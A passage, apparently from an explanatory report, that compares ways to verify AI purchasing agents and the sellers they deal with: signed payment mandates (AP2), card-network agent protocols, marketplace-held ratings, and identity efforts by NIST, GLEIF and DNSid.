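The website and the registry entry link to each other, which makes impersonation harder. To change both, an attacker would have to take over the website and steal the entry's key. But the company's server has to accept a customer it has never seen, and the links don't improve the ratings in the registry.

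### Signed permission to pay

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with PayPal and other companies in 2025, combines payments with proof of permission. It centers on the mandate, a signed credential that records what the user allowed. For example, employee 4821 could sign a mandate for one German-to-English translation costing at most $25. The translation company signs an offer for $20, and the payment goes through with both documents attached. The record also shows whether a person was present. If the purchasing agent tried to pay $90, the payment provider could refuse, and in a later dispute the firm could show that it never agreed to that amount.

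Hu and Rong point out that a mandate proves authorization but not that the agent chose sensibly. If the purchasing agent picks the wrong manual, the mandate is still valid. They add that AP2 relies at first on lists of approved participants, which makes it hard for unknown agents to join. AP2 isn't limited to bank cards, since Google and Coinbase published an extension for x402 payments along with it.

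Card networks use a similar method to recognise agents on shopping sites. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its web requests. The shop looks up the agent's public key in a directory and uses it to check the signature. The signature covers the shop's address and the time, so nobody can reuse it at another shop. The shop can then let the agent in while blocking other bots. However, an honest agent from a small developer looks like any other bot until Visa approves it.

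### Ratings held by a marketplace

A marketplace that verifies its sellers' identities could solve several of the registry's problems. It handles the payment, so it can confirm that a sale took place. It has each seller's legal name, so a seller it has banned can't easily return under a new name. It can also refund the buyer and delete a rating if the law requires it.

Checking sellers is also cheaper when one party does it for everyone. If verifying a translation company costs $30, 100 buyers who each verify it for a single job spend $3,000 in total. A marketplace that verifies it once for all of them spends $30, or 30 cents per job.

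Sellers can still fake ratings by buying from themselves or paying real people for praise. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. But a seller that buys its own $20 translation pays the marketplace's commission each time. At 10%, ten fake reviews cost $20, while ten ratings on Base cost about three cents.

This protection comes with dependence on the platform, which supporters of public registries object to. EU law currently limits that dependence a little by requiring platforms to explain the main factors behind their rankings and usually to give business users 30 days' notice before closing their accounts. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation that contains these rules.

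The marketplace could also publish its ratings in the public registry from a single known address. Buyers would list that address in `getSummary`, and the translator could leave the marketplace without losing its record. The boiler firm's address would stay off the blockchain. The technology for this exists, but the marketplace has little reason to do it, since its sellers could then leave more easily. A new marketplace might do it to attract sellers from a larger one.

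### What institutions are choosing

Of the public bodies and payment companies that have made a choice so far, most have chosen signed credentials and lists of approved agents. These organizations deal mainly with agents they already know.

The clearest example is from NIST, where *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project in February. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but no blockchain registry. For now, the project covers only agents inside companies and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the choice of standards is weak evidence about the $20 job. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the project was still at the planning stage in November.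 Meanwhile, in September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that his office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

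Mastercard has taken the same approach as Visa. Its Agent Pay service, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them special card numbers that work only within limits the customer has set.

*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) names the FIDO Alliance and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) among other groups working on ways to prove which company is behind an agent. GLEIF oversees a worldwide system of identification numbers for companies and also offers a signed digital version. With such a credential, the boiler firm would know which company to sue, even if the two had never dealt with each other. Companies pay for their number every year and must have their registration checked, which would also make fake customers expensive to create.

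Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs in July. Its system, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name, with cryptographic proof. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body. Innovation Labs' parent company, Identity Digital, runs domain-name registries and would benefit if every agent needed a domain.

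Domains are a sensible starting point because companies already have them and buyers recognise them. But if the translation company forgets to renew its domain, a stranger can buy it and receive the next manual a customer sends.
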